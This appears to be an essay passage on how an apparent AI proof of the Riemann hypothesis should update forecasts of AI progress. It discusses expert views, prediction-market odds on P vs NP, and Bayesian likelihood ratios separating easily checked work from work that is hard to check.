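Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He also points out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say that AI just solved whichever famous problem happened to suit it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. He thinks mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research, and that AI may be good enough to start improving itself within months.

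One reply is that the problem must have been easier than people thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares's answer that, if so, finding far more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier than people think. This is a good reason to widen a forecast, but finding that a problem in one field was unexpectedly easy doesn't show that problems in another field are easy.

In response, traders on a real-money market raised the probability that someone would resolve P vs NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to over 50% within about a week. To justify that change, the evidence would have to be at least 19 times as likely if the problem will be resolved by then as if it won't. The market also gave a 16% chance of a verified solution in the 37 days before 2027. If the daily chance stayed constant, that would imply an 85% chance before 2028. The two market probabilities are consistent only if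 traders suspected that a proof already existed and would soon appear. Mowshowitz thought the 16% was too high and the probabilities for 2029 and later were too low.

Williams is more cautious and suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can check 17 million lines of proof without human judgment, and developers can use such checks to train their models, but no program can check a wedding plan or a research agenda in the same way. METR's November tests support Williams's concern, since its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

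How far a proof should move a forecast about another AI ability depends on how much more likely the proof would be if AI were going to gain that ability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be good at hard-to-check work by 2028. If a proof in 2026 would be twice as likely given that outcome as without it, the proof should raise the forecast to 67%. If success in mathematics comes mostly from automatic checking, the proof might be only 1.1 times as likely, and the forecast should rise to 52%. The case for moving a date earlier is therefore strongest for work with clear tests, such as writing verified software or finding faster algorithms. AI research includes both kinds of work. A program can measure whether a new training method is faster, but whether the method was worth looking for is still largely a matter of judgement.
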